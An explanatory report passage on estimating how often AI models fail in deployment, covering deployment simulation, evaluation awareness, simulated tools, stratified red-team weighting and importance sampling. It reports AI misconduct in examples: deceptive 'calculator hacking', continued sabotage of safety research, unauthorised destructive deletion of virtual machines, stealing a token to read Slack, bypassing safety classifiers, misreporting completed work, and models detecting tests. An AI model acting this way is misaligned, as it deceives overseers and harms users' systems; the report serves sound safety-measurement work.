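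Comparing real and generated tasks one pair at a time can't reveal wrong frequencies, because every task may look realistic even if the model generates far too many of one kind. A classifier trained on large sets of real and generated tasks can detect wrong frequencies for common kinds of task. If bug fixes make up 20% of generated tasks and 10% of real ones, that difference alone can raise the classifier's accuracy from 50% to 55%. But if a dangerous context occurs once per 100,000 real tasks and ten times per 100,000 generated ones, the difference raises accuracy only to 50.0045%. No practical test would detect that, although the estimated number of failures from this context would be ten times too high.

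The most direct way to check a usage model is to test whether it predicts failures. Testers can run one AI system on contexts from the usage model and on newly recorded ones, then compare the failure rates. Williams and colleagues did this for recorded contexts by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and on later ones from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The failure rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors in their forecasts came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

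## Running an unreleased model in contexts drawn from real use

Recorded conversations show which situations come up in use, but the replies in them come from an older model. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and described it in June 2026, after testing it on GPT-5 series releases.

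### The procedure

Williams and colleagues take four steps before a release:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Each message, with everything before it, forms a prefix.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a new reply to each prefix in an environment that imitates the real product. This is called resampling.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misalignment that OpenAI does not yet track.
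4. They add any important new kinds to the list of failures, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and have the graders label the replies.

The forecast is the share of replies that a grader flags, so 24 flagged replies out of 200,000 give a forecast of 12 per 100,000. After release, the same grader labels real traffic to check the forecast. The grader's instructions have to stay fixed until that check is done, since rewording them could change the measured rate more than the new model does.

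OpenAI includes the audit because it can forecast rates only for failures it has defined. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The audit would have caught this behavior before release, but it was an easy case because calculator hacking was more common in GPT-5.1 than any other misaligned behavior in the study.

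### Only one new reply

The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not show how users would react to the candidate or what the candidate would do next. Suppose the candidate flatters users slightly more than its predecessor did. Twenty flattering replies in a row could reinforce a user's delusion, even if no single reply breaks a rule. The simulation could miss this harm because the first nineteen replies would come from the predecessor.

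Simulating more than one turn would require another model to play the user, and that model's mistakes would add error to the estimates. OpenAI tried multiple turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. This suggests that simulating only one turn does little to distort the estimated rates of most failures in chat. Failures that build up over many turns could still be more common than forecast.

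The older model's replies may also influence the candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which outside evaluators had models continue sessions where an AI agent had already taken small steps to undermine safety research. A late version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In tests without this earlier sabotage, the evaluators saw no sabotage by Mythos Preview. A candidate might similarly pick up good or bad habits from its predecessor's replies.

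### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the product (environment error) or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will meet (prefix error). Once the new model is in use, developers can separate the two by also running the simulation on the new model's own conversations. For GPT-5.4, this gives three rates, all for replies written by GPT-5.4:

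| Rate | Source of the conversations | Where GPT-5.4 wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GPT-5.2 traffic | Simulation |
| Replay | GPT-5.4 traffic | Simulation |
| Real | GPT-5.4 traffic | ChatGPT |

Apart from chance, the forecast and replay rates differ only because of the conversations, and the replay and real rates differ only because of the environment. The two errors multiply:

forecast / real = (forecast / replay) × (replay / real)

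Suppose the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the replay rate is 10 and the real rate is 30 (all numbers are invented). The old conversations doubled the estimate and the environment cut it to a third, so the forecast is two-thirds of the real rate. Williams and colleagues measure such misses by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, which they call the symmetric multiplicative error. The separate errors are 2 and 3, but they act in opposite directions, so the overall error is only 1.5.

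Williams and colleagues used this comparison to trace the largest misses for GPT-5.4 to the environment. The worst miss was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The forecast rested on only about three flagged replies among roughly 200,000, but sampling error could plausibly explain a true rate of 4 per 100,000, not 35. Since prefix error accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

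Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. That makes the result fairly encouraging, because a developer can fix its software before a release but can't collect conversations with a model that nobody has used yet.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

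A model that recognizes it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use, and the forecast would then be too low. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen.

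| Material | Detector calls it an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

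The 26.80% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one sabotage test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. In most of the other scheming tests, the model rarely or never mentioned an alignment test. The detector's results varied much less, ranging from 99% to 100% for every group of traditional tests.

The detector seems to have relied mainly on format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". When it mistook real traffic for a test, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations start from real messages, so they contain these cues about as often as real ones do.

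The comparison is good evidence that deployment simulation avoids the obvious signs that reveal traditional tests, but weaker evidence that a model can't tell a simulation from live use. Much of what the detector read was genuine conversation in both cases, so even a detector that ignored the new reply would have given similar rates. GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations. In a real forecast, the predecessor wrote them, and the candidate might notice that they are not its own.

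Other tests suggest that models can detect subtler differences. In a test described in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, outside evaluators asked models to distinguish real deployment data from sessions that reproduced deployment tasks with evaluation software. Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time with one method of reproducing the tasks and 74% with another.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, although evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. So even if a model rarely writes that it suspects a test, as in the OpenAI simulation, it may still treat the simulation as one.

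### Simulating tools

In ordinary chat, the prefix contains most of what the model needs, but a coding agent's session can depend on hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. To repeat the session exactly, testers would have to restore all of these to their state when the user sent the message, which is often impossible. They also can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, because they don't yet know whether it would leak data or delete something.

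OpenAI instead has a second language model supply the results of the tool calls. This tool simulator has four aids:

- **The original session.** If the candidate makes the same call as the older model did, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the recorded one.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the project in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and return what actually happens.
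- **A database of past tool calls and their results.** Examples from other sessions show what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up information but can't change anything.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The candidate first runs the test, which the simulator can actually execute in the container. It then opens a server log that the older model never looked at, so the simulator fetches the log through a read-only connection. Finally, the candidate tries to delete a folder in cloud storage. The simulator must not delete it, so it makes up a plausible response based on past calls.

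A grader can count the unauthorized attempt to delete the folder as a failure, whatever response the simulator makes up. The tool results leading up to that attempt matter more. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehavior, for instance because the agent looks for a way around them. A simulator in which every tool worked would remove this cause of misbehavior and give too low a failure rate. The original session helps because it records real outages and connection errors, but it becomes less useful the further the candidate departs from what the older model did.

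Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using only sessions for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 continued them with simulated tools. In the side-by-side test described earlier, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the four aids together raised the share of simulated sessions that passed for real from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, but less than the aids did in combination.

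A more direct way to check the simulator is to test whether it changes the failure rate. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, OpenAI found misalignment rates roughly within the error bars of those in the real sessions. The same replay comparison exposed the environment errors in ChatGPT. However, the error bars are wide for rare failures, so this check could miss substantial errors in the cases that matter most.

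### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI now publishes deployment simulation results in its system cards. For example, it used conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy.

To predict how rates will change between models, OpenAI simulates both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 replying to GPT-5.5 conversations and compares the results. This can cancel some of the error from the simulated environment. If the true rates are 50 and 70 per 100,000 and the simulation halves both, it gives 25 and 35, still a 40% increase. The error does not cancel if it affects one model more than the other, as might happen when the new model uses a poorly simulated tool more often.

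Besides the rise in sexual content, this comparison predicted about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, about 30% fewer cases in which the model misrepresents whether it has completed its work, and a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty. OpenAI called a change significant if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories, chance would produce up to two significant changes on average even if the models behaved identically, so one or two of these four predictions could easily be noise.

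OpenAI can't measure a candidate's environment error before release, so it uses the older model as a stand-in. It compared simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5 traffic and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Some error is unavoidable when failures are rare. If a simulation produces a flags and real traffic produces b, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a standard deviation of about

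√(1/a + 1/b)

If the true rates were equal, the measured rates would be within a factor of about 2.1 of each other 90% of the time with ten flags each, and within a factor of about 1.26 with 100 flags each. OpenAI found that noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but could not explain several of those for misalignment. The simulation of ChatGPT therefore still differs from the product in ways that affect misalignment.

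OpenAI also simulated internal coding work, where it rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those.

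### GPT-6 Astra and suspicion of simulated tools

The halving of serious flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra rests on small counts. On the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found 73 flags at severity 3 or above for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% drop. The drop is still unlikely to be due to chance, since its approximate 95% interval runs from 30% to 69%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

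Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. These gaps are much larger than any in the ChatGPT experiment. Part of the gap with the original traffic may reflect differences between models, because several models produced that traffic. But Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks, so Astra either suspects an evaluation more often or is more likely to write that suspicion down.

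If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it voiced suspicion, and those tasks were otherwise typical, the simulation would underestimate its failure rate by only about 10%. OpenAI also removed every task in which either model had voiced suspicion and still found a drop of about 57%. So written suspicion does not explain the difference between the models, though unwritten suspicion or weaker detection of Astra's misbehavior might. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside review, questions whether some of Astra's apparently better behavior is good news or a warning sign.

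OpenAI considers a different figure more informative about evaluation awareness, which is how often a judge model mistakes a simulated session for the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake 42.6% of the time with Astra's simulated sessions and 42% of the time with its own. Both rates are below the earlier 49.5%, but the judge was also a newer model, so the simulator may not have become worse. The judge also compares two finished sessions, which is different from noticing something odd while working. OpenAI's metagaming results are more reassuring, because the rates were almost identical in real and simulated coding traffic.

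Flaws in simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking exercises in which other language models supplied all the tool results. According to the system card, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. It also notes that in some real security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their task. A model that suspects a test may therefore behave worse instead of better, and models sometimes have this suspicion in real use too.

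### Replaying sessions that went wrong

Anthropic has used resampling to compare how models behave in situations known to be risky. When evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each take one action from there. Both models acted destructively less than half the time.

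These percentages are not incident rates, because Anthropic chose the sessions for their bad outcomes. Choosing sessions this way can also bias a comparison between models. If, for example, each of two models had a 20% chance of acting destructively in its own weak spots and a 2% chance in the other's, each would look ten times safer in sessions where the other had failed. Anthropic therefore used failures by both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. The test supports the ranking of the two models but is weak evidence of how much safer Mythos Preview is.

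Internal use can also supply a failure rate without simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate can't be compared directly with the 0.063% of coding tasks in which OpenAI's simulation flagged Astra, because the companies counted different failures and one task can involve many completions. Anthropic's figure also comes from employees, who may use the model differently from the public.

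## Weighting red-team and benchmark results by how often situations occur

Developers usually have red-team and benchmark results for a new model, and converting those into an incident rate would be cheaper than simulating a deployment. The conversion works if the test cases resemble what the model will meet in use and the developer knows how common each kind of situation is. Most published red-team results can't be converted this way, because the testers chose cases that were likely to make a model fail. Many also lack the necessary counts of failures and tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine safety disclosures for leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers for both.

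### The stratified estimator

The first step is to sort all use into strata, which are groups of similar scenarios that don't overlap. Testers then measure the failure rate within each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share of use, and add up the results:

estimated incident rate = Σ wₕ × (kₕ / nₕ)

Here wₕ is the share of use that falls in stratum h, nₕ is the number of tests in that stratum and kₕ is the number of failures. This is the scenario sum with strata in place of single scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same calculation for self-driving cars, but also multiplies each term by crash severity.

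Suppose a model's use falls into three strata (all numbers are invented):

| Stratum | Share of turns | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution per million turns | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 90% | 200,000 | 4 | 2 in 100,000 | 18 | 9 |
| Agentic coding | 9.9% | 50,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial attempts | 0.1% | 400 | 20 | 5% | 50 | 10.9 |
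| Total | 100% | 250,400 | 29 | | 77.9 | 14.8 |

The estimate is about 78 failures per million turns. Adversarial attempts make up one turn in 1,000 but account for 64% of the failures.

Dividing all 29 failures by all 250,400 tests would give 116 per million instead. That figure depends on how many tests of each kind the tester happened to run. With 10,000 more adversarial tests, it would rise to about 2,000 per million, even if the model and its use stayed the same. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of software that detects grievances in text, says that a pooled score over an arbitrary mix of strata "estimates no well-defined quantity".

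*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* estimates incidents by multiplying the average failure rate over 90 prompts by the number of queries, without accounting for how often such prompts occur in use. Google's Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers to these prompts, which would mean 141,400 incidents per million queries. If prompts like these make up 0.1% of real queries, they would cause about 141 incidents per million.

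Testers can sometimes correct the weights of an existing test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes labeling each test case by class, then weighting each class's results by its expected share of cases in operation instead of its share of the tests. Adding labels is easier than building a new, representative test set. But reweighting corrects only the proportions between classes, so the test cases within each class still have to be typical of that class in operation.

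The shares may be the weakest part of the estimate, since developers have to estimate them from usage data. If adversarial attempts made up 0.03% of turns instead of 0.1%, the total in the example would be about 43 per million. At 0.3%, it would be about 178. Further testing would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how often people attack the model.

A stratum is easier to test when it makes up a small share of use. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates with 95% confidence that a model with no failures on it has a failure rate of at most 0.57%. If the prompts were typical of adversarial attempts, this stratum could contribute at most 5.7 failures per million turns. With no failures on 520 ordinary chats, the upper limit for ordinary use would be about 5,200 per million.

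### Carrying the sampling error through

Each stratum's failure rate has a sampling error, and the errors combine as follows, where pₕ is the failure rate in stratum h:

standard error = √( Σ wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

In the example, this gives a standard error of 14.8 per million and a 95% interval of 49 to 107 per million. The interval is rough because two of the strata had only four or five failures. The 400 adversarial tests add more uncertainty than the 200,000 chat tests, so a few thousand more adversarial tests would narrow the interval more than the same number of chats.

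The range becomes much wider if we combine this sampling error with the uncertainty in the share. The low end of the interval at a share of 0.03% gives about 22 per million, and the high end at 0.3% gives about 245 per million.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes Neyman allocation, the classical rule for dividing a fixed number of tests among strata. Each stratum gets tests in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate of p. In the example, about 77% of the tests would go to chat, 19% to coding and 4% to adversarial attempts. With 250,000 tests, the standard error would be 10.5 per million, compared with 17.7 per million for the same number of random draws from all use.

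Neyman allocation requires the tester to know roughly how often the model fails in each stratum before testing it. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that Neyman allocation based on poor guesses of these rates can do worse than simple random sampling, while dividing the tests in proportion to each stratum's size consistently did better. If testers wrongly believe a stratum is safe, they may run too few tests there to discover the mistake. *TS-Neyman* reduces this problem by updating the estimated failure rates as results come in.

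These calculations also assume that the tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on one template. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 400 adversarial tests came from 16 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 118 independent tests. The standard error of the total would rise from 14.8 to about 22 per million.

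In adaptive red-teaming, an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial of an attack campaign, not 100 trials of single messages. To estimate how many attacks will succeed in real use, the tester must therefore multiply the success rate per campaign by the number of such campaigns.

Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, shows how reporting results in the wrong unit can prevent a conversion. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response, which is what matters to users, could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

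### Tests that resemble real cases

Weighting results by a stratum's share works only if the tests within it are typical of that stratum. Kaur compared the prompts in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other but only 0.055 to the real queries, which shows that they don't represent ordinary chat. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks that building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

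Small differences between test cases and real ones can matter because failures often cluster on a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from versions with an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

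If one in ten real cases (an invented share) contained the fraction 2/7, a test set without it would give a fifth of the true failure rate, and a test set with it in half the cases would give about four times the true rate. Both sets would look like ordinary mathematics problems, and a tester who didn't know about the weakness would have no reason to put the 2/7 cases in a separate stratum.

The conditions of a test attack, including the number of attempts, also have to match those in use. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a method for getting around a model's safeguards that had a published success rate of 89%. That rate was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request. When they repeated the experiment, a single response succeeded only about 20% of the time under most settings.

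Some test cases don't belong in the stratum. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that a benchmark had labeled as prohibited political activity. They found that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

### Strata with no tests

A clean result in one stratum is not evidence about another. Kaur gives the extreme example of a model that fails only in situations that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all real use. Unless something links the test cases to real ones, a test without failures puts no upper limit on the incident rate.

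The failure rate in an untested stratum could be as high as 100%, so the stratum adds its whole share of turns to the upper bound. If 0.5% of turns use a new payment tool that nobody has tested, the upper bound rises by 5,000 failures per million turns, about 64 times the total estimate for the other three strata.

A few tests can reduce this bound quickly. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 0.3%, so the payment tool can add at most 15 failures per million turns. Lowering that limit below one per million would take about 15,000 tests without a failure.

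*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a less extreme figure. It assigns a failure probability of 1/(2 + t) to a class of inputs that has passed t tests without a failure. An untested class therefore contributes half its share, or 2,500 per million in the example, which falls to about 5 per million after 1,000 tests without a failure. The formula averages over all possible failure rates, treating them as equally likely before testing, so the result can serve as a cautious estimate but not as an upper bound.

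Dividing use into very small strata can make the upper bound needlessly high. Suppose 100 strata each make up 1% of use, and the system has passed 1,000 tests in each. Bounding each stratum separately and adding the bounds, weighted by share of use, gives 3,000 failures per million. But because the tests are in proportion to use, the tester can treat them as one sample of 100,000, which gives a bound of 30 per million.

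### Why red-team cases overstate the failure rate

Red-teamers keep the attacks that work. An estimate based only on those attacks overstates the average success rate, even when every one came from a realistic attempt.

To see by how much, suppose a red team has 1,000 attack prompts. Fifty are strong and work 80% of the time, while the other 950 work 1% of the time. The average success rate is about 5%, as in the earlier example. If the red team tries each prompt once, it will get about 40 successes from the strong prompts and 10 from the weak ones. If it then retries the 50 prompts that succeeded on the same model, about 65% of them will work. Using 65% instead of 5% would raise the estimated total from 78 to about 678 failures per million turns.

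The same problem affects any test set built from a model's failures. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Relative scores can mislead too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed the examples that one model found easy and found that the remaining set could overstate the difficulty for that model. Filtering also changed the ranking of other models, with large random shifts as the filtering model got stronger. It also tended to keep examples that human annotators disagreed on, so some apparent failures may have been disputes about the right answer.

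OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include a set of attacks that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of them than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected given how it made the set. Part of Astra's lead could therefore come from the selection of prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

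After a developer has fixed the failures its red team found, red-team results can instead underestimate how often the model fails. The updated model may resist every saved attack but remain vulnerable to attacks nobody has tried. A clean result also means little if the attackers were weak. Kaur recommends running the same attack procedure on a model known to have the weakness, to measure how often the procedure finds it.

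To avoid selection bias, testers must choose cases before they know whether the model fails on them. They can define a population of attempts, such as all suspected attacks in last month's traffic, sample from it at random, and count both successes and failures. A red team's full log of attempts can also serve as the population, but only if the team's members are about as skilled and persistent as real attackers and have similar goals. Even then, real attackers may change their methods after release.

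Testers can still concentrate on risky cases if they record each case's chance of selection and divide each failure by that chance, a method called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose a filter marks 2,000 of a million recorded turns as possible attacks. The tester runs the new model on 1,000 of these and on 1,000 of the other 998,000. Each failure in the first group counts as 2, because the tester sampled half the group, and each failure in the second counts as 998. With 25 failures in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 50 per million turns. A single failure in the second group would have added 998, so the tester should sample many more unmarked turns before relying on the result.

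### Predicting real rates from past benchmark scores

A developer can also use benchmark scores to predict how often a model will fail in real use, without assuming that the benchmark cases are typical of that use. If models that do badly on a benchmark also fail more often in real use, the developer can estimate the relationship from past models and apply it to a new one.

Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the benchmark made up of conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the scores and the real rates:

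log(q) = α log(x) + β

Here x is the share of benchmark answers that broke the policy, q is the rate in real traffic, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. Williams and colleagues fitted the line to data from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's benchmark score to predict its rate in real traffic.

The predictions were within a factor of about 2.1 for seven of the nine categories, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate for those seven. The other two predictions were far too low, and both were in categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, the predicted rate was 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6.

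For nonviolent wrongdoing, the earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the prompts, so GPT-5.4's score of zero was far outside the range of the fit. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Williams and colleagues added half a failure to every count, and the forecast depends heavily on that half. One failure by GPT-5.4 would have raised the forecast from 0.7 to about 1.7. If the benchmark had contained ten times as many prompts and GPT-5.4 had passed them all, the forecast would have been about a sixth as large.

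Three earlier models are too few because a line has two unknowns, the slope and the intercept, which leaves only one further data point to show how well the line fits. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the data are:

| Model | Benchmark answers that broke the policy | Real rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

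The first three rows give a slope of about 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 12, so the data are compatible with real failures becoming more common as benchmark scores improve. Even with 20 earlier models and the same scatter, a forecast this far outside their range would be uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction.

Developers can't easily collect 20 comparable models, because the benchmarks keep changing. OpenAI introduced the current set after models scored almost perfectly on an earlier one. By the time of GPT-5.6, it had merged the categories for hate and harassment, and it warned that changes in policies, graders and datasets make older scores hard to compare. Using one slope for all nine categories, with a separate intercept for each, would use the data better, since it would estimate ten unknowns from 27 points. It would not solve the problem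 of scores at or near zero.

Benchmark scores were also poor at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For this test, Williams and colleagues compared the raw scores of successive models rather than using the fitted line. Among 13 cases in which a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmark got the direction right in 7, compared with 12 for deployment simulation. Three of the benchmark's six misses were ties on extremism, where none of the models had any benchmark failures. In the other three, the benchmark score and the real rate moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, the share of benchmark answers with disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

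Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a fitted line, but they found and corrected a mistake in the fit after they had seen the real rates for GPT-5.4. The correction increased the number of categories in which the line beat the simulation from one to three, out of nine. They therefore don't treat the simulation's remaining advantage as confirmed, even though it was statistically significant (p = 0.047).

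## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Weighting test results by how often situations occur works only if the tests produce some failures to count. Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error (the standard error divided by the rate) of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million. Even at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per trial, a developer would pay $100,000 to test each new version of the model.

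Testers can use fewer inputs if they make failures more common than they are in use and then correct the estimate for this. They can also measure how close a model comes to failing on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the failure rate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which engineers also use to speed up the testing of automated vehicles, draws failure-prone cases more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is Σ p(x) f(x). If the tester draws case x with probability q(x) instead, multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

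Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from q, the proposal distribution. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q and calculate

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)

The ratio p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) is the weight of case i. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as q gives some probability to every case in which the system can fail.

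Suppose a scenario occurs once in 10,000 uses, and the system fails in 1% of those cases and never fails elsewhere, so its true failure rate is one per million uses. If the tester draws this scenario half the time, 20,000 trials will include it about 10,000 times and produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one per million. With about 100 failures, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 10%. Direct testing would need about 100 million trials to achieve the same precision.

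With only two kinds of case, this amounts to testing two strata separately. Importance sampling is more general because every case can have its own weight, and a computer can search for a good proposal distribution. The ideal one would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single trial would be enough to determine it. But the tester would need to know the failure rate already to construct this distribution.

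### When the proposal distribution neglects a failure

Now suppose the system also fails in a second scenario, which the tester doesn't know about. This scenario occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the system fails in it half the time. That adds five failures per million uses, so the true rate is six per million.

The tester still spends half the trials on the first scenario and draws the other half from the rest of use in natural proportions. Those 10,000 trials have about a 5% chance of showing a failure in the second scenario. In the other 95% of repetitions of the test, the tester reports about one failure per million with a relative standard error of 10%. The computed standard error is small because it reflects only the failures the tester saw.

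If a failure in the second scenario turns up, it has a weight of about 2 and adds 100 per million to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, since an estimate of 101 in 5% of repetitions and 1 in the other 95% averages out to 6. But a single run will give an estimate that is either far too low or far too high.

The rule of three gives a more cautious reading of the same data. After 10,000 trials with no failure outside the first scenario, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 300 per million. The test gives a precise estimate only for the first scenario.

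### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmless reply one time and a failure the next. A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, because those inputs cause it only occasionally, or both. The elicitation probability e(x) is the chance that a sampled reply to input x contains the failure. If each input counts as a scenario, e(x) is the conditional failure probability in the scenario sum, so the incident rate is the average of e(x) over the deployment distribution.

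A failure rate of one per million could mean that one input in a million always fails, or that every input fails once in a million replies. If a tester sampled ten million replies to one typical input, the first kind of failure would almost certainly not appear, and the second would appear about ten times. The risks also differ, because anyone who finds an input that always fails can share it with others.

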